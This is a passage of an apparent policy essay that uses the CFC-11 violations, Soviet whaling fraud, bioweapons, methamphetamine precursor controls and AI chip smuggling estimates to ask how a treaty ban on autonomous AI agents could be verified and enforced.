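Atmospheric readings still don't match what countries report for another gas, HFC-23. Factories create this potent greenhouse gas as a by-product of making refrigerants. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members of the Montreal Protocol asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their observations voluntarily. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, especially in the Global South, but couldn't agree on how host countries would run them. Nor did they agree on new measures against illegal trade.

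Meanwhile, the existing monitoring network is shrinking. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The Antarctic ozone hole had been among the smallest in decades, which may make it harder to persuade governments to pay for monitoring.

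Unlike the CFC-11 in China, some emissions come from a use that the treaty has long allowed. Factories may use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, meaning ingredients for other products, because the process should consume them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that factories emit more of these chemicals than scientists had expected. According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years.

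### Are AI services as close a substitute?

The CFC record suggests that a ban's success depends less on the average quality of a substitute than on how well it serves the customers who like it least. Carmakers gave up CFCs easily, but owners of old cars kept buying them from smugglers. Under an agent ban, the hardest customers to satisfy would be fast traders and others who can't wait for human approval. Their demand would not fade as it did when old cars wore out, because acting quickly would still give them an advantage. Better AI services would help only if they reduced the need to wait.

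The leading AI companies might come to support a ban, as DuPont did, because they would sell the services that remained legal. They could lose customers to illegal agents, so they would have a reason to report them. But the CFC companies also controlled most of the supply, whereas anyone can assemble an agent from a public model.

Paying countries to comply would be harder too. The Multilateral Fund's $695 million is very little next to the trillions of dollars that an agent ban might cost a large economy in RAND's model.

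The foam makers' switch back to CFC-11 also shows the risk of restricting a substitute too soon. If a government banned agents and later limited how many AI services one person could supervise, every firm that had moved to those services would gain more by evading the ban.

### Would an agent leave a trace?

Scientists caught the CFC-11 violation using evidence that didn't depend on the violator's reports. CFC-11 is very well suited to this kind of detection because it has no natural source, survives for decades and spreads through the whole atmosphere. An observatory in Hawaii could therefore pick up signs of new emissions in eastern Asia.

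A running agent also uses electricity, gives off heat and sends data over networks. But lawful AI services do too, so these physical signs wouldn't tell inspectors which of the two they had found. The CFC-11 scientists had a similar problem, because old foam was lawfully leaking about 54,000 tonnes a year, which made an extra 13,000 tonnes hard to recognise. Lawful AI use would probably hide illegal agents much better than the foam hid the extra CFC-11.

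An agent's actions may be easier to detect than the computing it uses. An agent that runs a business has to place orders, move money and write to people, and one of those people might notice something odd, as Taifun's Belgian customer did. The firm using the agent could reduce that risk by having an employee sign the messages.

Slow detection is another difficulty. Scientists took about five years to report the CFC-11 violation and another year to trace about half of the illegal gas to its source. The delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly. NOAA expects the illegal gas to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere, provided production stays low. A dangerous AI agent, by contrast, might do most of its harm within days.

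## What happens when governments themselves break the rules and file false reports?

The foam makers who brought back CFC-11 were private firms, and the Chinese government cracked down on them after scientists exposed the problem. In whaling, the worst offender was a government, the Soviet Union. It belonged to the commission that limited whaling, owned the ships that broke the limits and wrote the reports that hid the violations. It began cheating in 1948, and the rest of the world did not learn how much it had cheated until 1993.

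### How the whaling commission worked

In 1946, whaling countries signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The commission set catch limits, minimum lengths, seasons and closed areas. Its early Antarctic quota was a single total for all countries, counted in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales.

The commission relied on governments' own reports to know whether whalers were keeping to these limits. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015) explain in *What's the catch?* that nobody independent could check the reports until 1972. Each factory ship, a large vessel that processed whales killed by smaller catcher boats, had to carry an inspector, but the inspector came from the ship's own country.

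The convention also let governments lawfully exceed the limits in two ways. A government that formally objected to a decision in time did not have to follow it. A government could also issue permits to kill as many whales as it chose for scientific research.

In 1982 the members voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero. This moratorium took effect in 1986 and still allows some indigenous peoples, such as those in Greenland and Alaska, to hunt whales.

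### Targets instead of profit

Smugglers of drugs and CFCs broke the law for money, but Soviet whaling fleets broke the rules to meet state production targets, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling*. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell based the paper on interviews with former Soviet whalers and biologists and on formerly secret reports. State planners gave each fleet monthly and yearly targets. Crews that met a target earned a 25% bonus, and crews that beat it by 20% earned a 60% bonus. Officers who fell short risked demotion.

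Planners often based the next target on the last result. The *Sovetskaya Rossia* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons for the 1961–62 season and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000. If a fleet beat its target by 10% every year and each result became the next target, its output in the fifth year would be 61% above the first target.

Soviet fleets killed whales faster than the populations could recover. In 1967, scientists with two of the fleets warned in a secret report that whaling had ruined large areas such as the Gulf of Alaska, and that 72% of one fleet's catch and 86% of the other's were below the legal size. Soviet planners usually ignored such warnings.

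Soviet whaling crews were judged mainly on the weight of whales they caught, regardless of what they did with them. Some carcasses rotted during the long tow to the factory ship, and the crew measured and counted them before throwing them overboard. There was little demand for many of the products. The Soviet Union as a whole may have gained nothing from much of the illegal catch, but crews earned bonuses and officials could boast of record results, so the price of whale oil would have been a poor guide to why they cheated.

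### Two sets of records

The crew filled in a form called a whale passport for each whale, recording its species, sex and length, and where and when they killed it. These records were mostly accurate because Soviet scientists used them for research.

The ship's inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then prepared a false version of the records for the outside world. They deleted protected whales or relabelled them as species that the fleet could legally hunt. They removed calves, nursing mothers and whales from closed areas, and added half a metre or a metre to the recorded lengths of slightly undersized whales. They left in a few violations so that the records would look realistic. According to most of the people interviewed, the fisheries ministry in Moscow coordinated the figures from all the fleets before sending them abroad.

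The false reports also had to include enough whales to account for the oil and meat that the fleets brought home. This is probably why the Soviet Union reported about 8,000 more Antarctic fin whales than it killed. The table shows the main species in the Antarctic catch from 1946 to 1986.

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
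| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |

The Soviet Union killed at least 338,336 whales in 40 years of Antarctic whaling but reported only 185,778. Ivashchenko and colleagues estimate that it killed about 180,000 whales illegally worldwide. That is close to the difference between the totals killed and reported, so the estimate probably leaves out many whales that were killed illegally but reported under a false species or length. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* later revised the North Pacific totals to at least 190,183 killed and 169,638 reported.

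Few outsiders could have seen this. In November 1966, one fleet sailed into the Arabian Sea and killed 238 humpback whales in 10 days. On the voyage home, officers told crews how to answer if anyone asked about the catch.

Soviet fleets killed almost 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand in 1959–61. The population collapsed, forcing both countries to close their shore whaling stations. Lawful whalers saw the decline but did not know its cause.

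### How the truth came out

In November 1993, Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to Russian president Boris Yeltsin, revealed the illegal whaling at a conference on marine mammals. The figures might still be secret if the Soviet Union had not collapsed two years earlier.

Soviet rules required staff to destroy the whale passports within months, after scientists had analysed them. The biologist Dmitriy Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them because he thought it was wrong to waste original data. They form a complete record of 15 years of whaling by one fleet. Other researchers later found whaling reports in a state archive in Vladivostok. The IWC has since accepted the corrected figures.

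### Why the national inspectors failed

The ministry that ran Soviet whaling also appointed and paid the inspectors, who received the same bonuses for large catches as the whalers. An inspector who enforced the rules would also have spent months at sea with a crew that was losing money as a result.

A few inspectors tried to enforce the rules. In 1968 one of them cabled Moscow that the *Vladivostok* fleet was killing bowhead whales, a protected species, and asked for the fleet to leave the area. The captain continued for two weeks before the ministry ordered the fleet to stop. The inspector's report for that season lists 869 violations, for which the ministry fined 21 people a total of 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles each. A whaler on the average salary earned a bonus of about 75 roubles for meeting a single month's target. Captains and harpooners earned more, so the fines would have mattered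 even less to them.

The inspectors on another fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, wrote in 1967 that their main task was to help meet production targets and reduce violations. They also admitted that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had followed the rules strictly. The fleet killed 132 protected right whales that season, and the ministry issued a fine for one of them.

### Foreign observers

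Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships in 1955. The Soviet Union and others resisted, and the observers didn't come aboard until 1972. They had the right to watch the whole operation and see all the records immediately.

The observers on Soviet ships all came from the Japanese whaling industry. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, so some of them had a reason to ignore violations. Officers sometimes invited an observer to a cabin for food and a lot of vodka while the crew brought illegal whales aboard. Even an honest observer couldn't be on deck 24 hours a day.

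Former Soviet whaling scientists have since shown that one fleet continued to falsify its records. Its crew might kill three minke whales and record them as two larger ones. The scientists think other fleets probably did the same, but they have direct evidence only for this one.

Inspectors on land had problems too. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States sent two biologists who spoke fluent Japanese to observe at Japanese coastal stations. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote the observers' supervisor as saying that the Japanese sometimes sent them to the wrong station, hundreds of miles away, or lied about when the whales would arrive. The observers were lucky to see half of the landings in a season.

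### Testing Japan's figures

The true Soviet records also let scientists check other countries' reports. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared the lengths of female sperm whales that Japanese fleets reported in the southern hemisphere with those in Tormosov's records. The Soviet and Japanese fleets had hunted in similar waters, so they should have found whales of similar sizes. Until 1972, whalers could not legally kill sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long.

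| | Soviet fleet, true records | Japanese fleets, official reports |
|---|---|---|
| Females killed, 1960–1971 | 5,536 | 5,799 |
| Of these, 11.6 m or longer | 153 (2.8%) | 5,686 (98.1%) |
| Females killed from 1972 | 4,153 | 1,665 |
| Of these, 11.6 m or longer | 171 (4.1%) | 152 (9.1%) |

Before 1972, Japan reported that 88.5% of the females it caught were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. Female lengths naturally vary much more than that. Greater skill at picking out large females probably does not explain the Japanese figures, because Soviet crews also wanted large whales, whose weight counted towards their targets. Ivashchenko and Clapham had found the same pattern in the North Pacific. In August 1969, Japanese fleets there reported that 454 of the 461 females they caught were of legal size. A Soviet fleet in the same area killed 250 females that month, and only 8 were of legal size.

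The share of large females in Japan's southern catch fell to 9.1% once foreign observers were aboard. This is strong evidence that the lengths reported earlier were false, but it doesn't show that the observers saved many whales. The minimum length for sperm whales also fell to 9.2 metres in 1972, which made many previously undersized whales legal to catch and gave crews less reason to lie about them.

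The commission had known for years that something was wrong. Its report on a 1965 meeting mentions "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the size limit on a large scale. Japan and others were also getting suspiciously little oil per whale. The report did not name the countries responsible, and the commission did nothing about it.

### Lawful ways out of the moratorium

Norway used its right to object to the moratorium (The Nordic Page, *Greenpeace Protests Whale Hunting Renewal in Norway*, 2012) and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland did not object at first, but it left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

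Japan withdrew its own objection under American pressure and used scientific permits instead. From 1987 it sent ships to the Antarctic to kill whales for research, and sold the meat. Australia challenged this at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. In March 2014 the court ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme at the time were not for scientific research, mainly because Japan could not justify killing so many whales for the programme's stated aims. It ordered Japan to revoke them. The next day, Norway announced it would keep its quota of 1,286 whales, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway Keeps Whaling Quota, Environmentalists React* (2014).

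The court had rejected one programme but not outlawed scientific whaling. Japan designed a new programme with a smaller catch. *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* (Reed, 2015) reported that by July 2015 Japan had confirmed it would return to the Antarctic. Japan left the commission in 2019. It now hunts commercially in its own waters and has stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

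Only these three countries have hunted whales commercially in recent years, and Iceland may stop. AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that Iceland's government plans to submit a whaling bill in February 2027 and is particularly considering a permanent ban. Icelandic whalers had caught 80 of the 150 fin whales in their 2026 quota by early September.

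Demand seems weak elsewhere too. Norwegian whalers caught 418 minke whales in 2026, about a quarter of their quota of 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). In August the operator of Japan's factory ship sent it to the port of Hakata to encourage local people to eat more whale meat, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut*.

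The moratorium survived another challenge in 2026. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) describes a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Critics have long accused Japan of trading aid for small countries' votes, but Grenada withdrew this resolution before a vote, on the last day of the commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia.

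### Did the whales recover?

Jennifer D. (2026) argues in *IWC70 Hobart 2026* that much whaling has escaped the whaling moratorium, because whalers have killed more than 45,000 whales since 1986, or about 1,100 a year. That is far fewer than before the moratorium, when Soviet and Japanese fleets killed more than 18,000 sperm whales in the North Pacific in 1966 alone.

Several whale populations have recovered well. Only a few hundred humpbacks were left off eastern Australia in the early 1960s, and there are now tens of thousands. The moratorium explains only part of the recovery, because the commission had banned the hunting of southern humpbacks in 1963 and their numbers were rising long before the moratorium took effect in 1986. Vegetable oils and petroleum products had also replaced whale oil in most uses, so a large industry might not have returned even without a ban.

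Antarctic blue whales remain far below their original numbers. Soviet fleets killed 681 right whales in the North Pacific but reported only 11, and researchers later estimated that only about 30 were left in the eastern part of that ocean.

### Secret biological weapons

The Soviet Union also broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

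The Soviet government set up an organisation called Biopreparat at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat developed weapons under the cover of civilian work on drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The equipment didn't show whether the Soviets were making weapons, because vaccine factories can grow bacteria in the same kind of tanks.

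Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Profit played no part here either; Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme.

### What would national declarations be worth under an agent ban?

Suppose a treaty banned autonomous AI agents and required each government to declare its large data centres and what they were running. A government could cheat by reporting an agent as a collection of lawful AI services, much as Soviet officials reported protected whales as legal species.

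Inspectors could compare the work a government declared with the electricity and chips that a data centre used, just as the commission could have compared catches with oil. This would help them find undeclared computing. But if the government listed an agent as a service, and that agent used 5 million of the data centre's 100 million chip-hours, the total would still be correct. Inspectors would therefore also need to see the software, the instructions it received and a record of what it did.

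An inspector employed by a ministry that is also trying to speed up AI research would be in much the same position as the inspectors on Soviet whaling ships. Foreign inspectors would be better, but it matters where they come from. The United States and China might watch each other more carefully than Japan's whalers watched the Soviet fleets. But if both were secretly running agents, both might prefer weak inspections. Observers from countries with no large AI companies would have less to hide, though they might also know less about the systems. Governments would also be much more reluctant to let foreigners inspect their best AI models than their whale catches.

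Insiders exposed both Soviet programmes, and a treaty could encourage others by offering rewards and asylum. But a large Soviet whaling fleet had more than a thousand people aboard, while a few engineers might be enough to run an illegal agent, leaving fewer potential informants. Insiders can also take many years to come forward. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the weapons convention took effect, and the whaling figures stayed secret for 45 years.

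A government might also break the ban without expecting to make money. Its officials might have targets to meet for automated research, or believe that a rival was already cheating. Estimates of the economic gain from evasion would then understate the temptation to run an agent.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to let governments object to the treaty or leave it. Norway and Japan hunt whales openly, so other countries know roughly how many they kill, and the harm is limited because the catches are small. A country that openly allowed AI agents could do much more damage by selling access to customers worldwide. But if the treaty offered no lawful way out, some governments would refuse to join and others might join and cheat.

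## Can controlling an essential input enforce the ban?

If inspectors can't tell an illegal agent from a lawful service, a government might instead control an input that both need. Some products are easy to hide but depend on an input that only a few firms make, and watching those firms takes far fewer people than watching every possible user. Such inputs include a chemical used to cook a drug in home laboratories and the advanced chips used for AI, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

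How long control of an essential input lasts depends largely on how quickly someone can find a substitute or develop a new source. Drug enforcement is an unusually clear test of this.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

In the early 1990s, most American methamphetamine was made from ephedrine, an ingredient of cold remedies. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and the closely related pseudoephedrine. Over 18 months ending in 1995, US drug agents and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for traffickers. In mid-1995, the US agents also closed two American suppliers that may have provided more than half of the chemicals the trade used.

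In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used the closures as a natural experiment. They tracked monthly drug prices and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests, mostly with data from California, and looked for an abrupt change in mid-1995. Gradual changes in policing or users' habits could hardly explain one. This partly answers Mejia's objection that changes in enforcement are rarely independent of the drug market, but the whole country lost its supply at once, so there was no unaffected market for comparison.

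| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months of the peak |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | −35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

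Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Few of the efforts against street dealers described earlier had effects this large. But the benefit lasted only about a year and a half.

*Methamphetamine precursor chemical control 1990s* reports that traffickers adapted by using other chemicals and diverting shipments from distributors in the US and abroad, even though the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments were cooperating closely with the US. Thirty years later, a witness told the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) that methamphetamine in the US was more than 90% pure, so it is at least as strong as before the 1995 action.

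Input controls can also change who runs the trade. Small producers had long supplied the Czech methamphetamine market when the government began to regulate their ingredients. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime and foreign groups then became more involved, with no clear fall in use or harms.

### US controls on AI chips

A new chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that only a few companies can make, so a control on chips ought to work for longer than one on ephedrine. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the department began requiring licences for the H20 as well.

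Smugglers met part of the remaining demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's, roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's capacity. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

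### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

To estimate diversion, the researchers added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving chips bought by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers reduced the total because courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

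A simplified version shows how much the total depends on that last step. Suppose that three quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and that the reports are 80% accurate overall. That leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing this by the share of smuggling that has come to light gives the total.

| Share detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
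|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection could account for almost all of the model's range. The researchers used a median detection rate of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

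The 25% detection rate is a judgement, based partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier deals. The comparisons may still be too optimistic, since selling these chips is legal inside China and the authorities there have little reason to help. But large schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones. If investigators have already found the largest, the undiscovered ones may add less to the total than a 25% detection rate implies.

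The resale estimate starts from the number of sellers in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for that year and between 20 and 200 for 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed these sellers handled about 82% of the trade, with buyers arranging the rest themselves. For example, if 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000, and the whole trade would be about 183,000. The full model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

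Epoch AI then averaged the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The resulting range was narrower than either model's own. That is reasonable if the models' errors are unrelated, but both models depend on much the same newspaper investigations, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

### How other estimates compare

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS work to 2025. The table shows the central estimates as Epoch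 AI calculated them.

| | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in number of chips because Epoch AI thinks newer models made up a larger share of the smuggled chips. The similarity between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took parts of its resale model from CNAS.

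CNAS's own researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that appear in documents. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found trade data on 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, the two sets of records cover around 500 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

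C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and a search of public records would miss most of what smugglers hide. But the difference shows how much of the larger figure comes from a few big allegations and an assumption about detection. Nobody has an independent physical measurement of smuggled chips comparable to the atmospheric readings that exposed the illegal CFC-11.

### Where the checks failed

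US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees, including an executive, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China through another company. The indictment specifically alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the company that bought the servers did not have room to store or use so many. If that is true, visiting its premises or checking its electricity supply would have raised doubts that its paperwork did not.

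In Operation Gatekeeper, which the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using papers that misstated what the goods were and where they were going. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

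Megaspeed's case is less clear. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or may have been somewhere else for an innocent reason, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors see some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang also said he believed that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, but not that Nvidia had knowingly sold to any of them.

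In these cases, companies faced most of the scrutiny when they bought the chips and much less afterwards. CNAS recommends that exporters notify the government whenever a restricted chip changes hands or moves to another country. The US could then notice that a company had bought far more chips than it could use, without waiting for someone to report it.

### Smugglers' profits and the enforcement budget

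Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One reported order cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million, and another cost $180 million and sold for $230 million.

These markups are small for a banned good, no higher than the bottom of Miron's range for cocaine. They also imply an upper limit on the share of chips that the authorities intercept. By our earlier formula, if lost shipments were the smugglers' only added cost, a markup of 1.5 would mean that they lost a third of their shipments, and a markup of 2 would mean that they lost half. But the markup must also cover transport, bribes and the risk of prison, so the true share is probably much lower.

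At these markups, $2.5 billion of servers would sell for $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion more than they cost. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had a total budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS. Only about $55 million of the bureau's money went to enforcing export controls, while CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals. The White House asked Congress to give the bureau $313 million for the following year. More enforcement might pay for itself, since CNAS calculates that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

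### Can the government track chips after the sale?

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to keep track of advanced chips abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported chip the bill covers. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose among several mechanisms, and that regular inspections would satisfy the requirement. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could move its chips beforehand, or bring some back.

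The strictest option would require each chip to answer signals from servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. If only the chip itself can produce the right reply, a smuggler can't put another computer near the server to answer for it, as Chinese bitcoin miners apparently did with foreign proxies. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key, or if the owner disconnected the chip and accepted the consequences.

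In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since developed tracking software called Fleet Intelligence and said it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use it.

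As of December 4, 2026, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two other bills in the package. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar products to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would apply controls earlier in the supply chain by restricting sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

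The government has also tightened its rules without waiting for Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the US. The rule also covers chips for data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, which is the kind of renting abroad described earlier.

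### Both governments are now restricting sales

Since January 2026 the US has considered applications to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies and charged a 25% tariff on the chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

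China's government had meanwhile restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing capacity as all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate.

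### Are leaky controls better than none?

Controls can leak and still make a difference, because smuggled chips cost more and are harder to obtain in very large numbers. Chinese developers have had few good alternatives to American chips. CNAS found that, of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Without the controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more American chips openly and at lower prices.

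Critics argue that the controls enrich smugglers and encourage China to make its own chips. Beijing has refused to admit many H200s, which supports the second claim, since a government that expected a reliable supply would have less reason to turn chips away. But China might have wanted its own chip industry anyway, and its import restrictions are leaving Chinese companies short of computing power in the meantime.

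The two arguments may be about different periods. The action against ephedrine worked for about 18 months, until traffickers found other supplies. The chip controls may work until China can make enough good chips of its own, which will probably take much longer, though smuggling reduces how much the US gains from the delay. A ban that depended on chip controls would therefore be strongest in its first years and would later need the cooperation of every country that could make advanced chips.

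The size of the markup would matter more to some violators than to others. Our online spare-parts company spends $1 million a year on computing. If running an illegal agent meant paying 1.5 times as much, the company's gain from evading the ban would fall from $0.9 million to $0.4 million. At twice the price, it would lose $0.1 million. In the version of the example where delay is costly, it would still gain more than $4 million.

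The company might not need smuggled chips, because the same chips can run both permitted services and forbidden agents. Location checks could show that its chips were in the declared data centre, but not what they were running. Chip controls would be more useful against training a new leading model, which takes a very large number of chips in one place, than against running agents. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If violators diverted 1% of that to agents, and each agent needed a whole H100-equivalent, they could run 220,000 agents at once.

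## Can a ban hold when the product is information that can be copied?

Chip controls depend on chips being scarce objects. Weights and agent software are files, and once one copy exists, another costs almost nothing.

Our earlier price formula shows how much easy copying weakens a ban. A drug seller with production costs of 100, a one-in-five chance of seizure and a penalty of 200 had to charge 175. Someone who sells copies of a file has almost no production cost and loses no stock when the police take a copy, so they only have to charge enough to cover the expected penalty, which is 0.2 × 200 = 40. Many people distribute software for free, and a ban can't deter their users by raising the price.

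Nobody can undo a publication either. Suppose 20 laboratories each hold the weights of a dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance per year of publishing or leaking them. The chance that none of them does so in ten years is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2%. A customs service that misses only one shipment in 50 has done very well, but a single leak is enough to defeat a ban on model weights.

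### The export ban on encryption

In the 1990s, the United States tried to control exports of strong encryption software, which is easy to copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans could use any encryption at home, but the government classed the strong software as a munition, like tanks and missiles, so nobody could export it without a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on who should get one.

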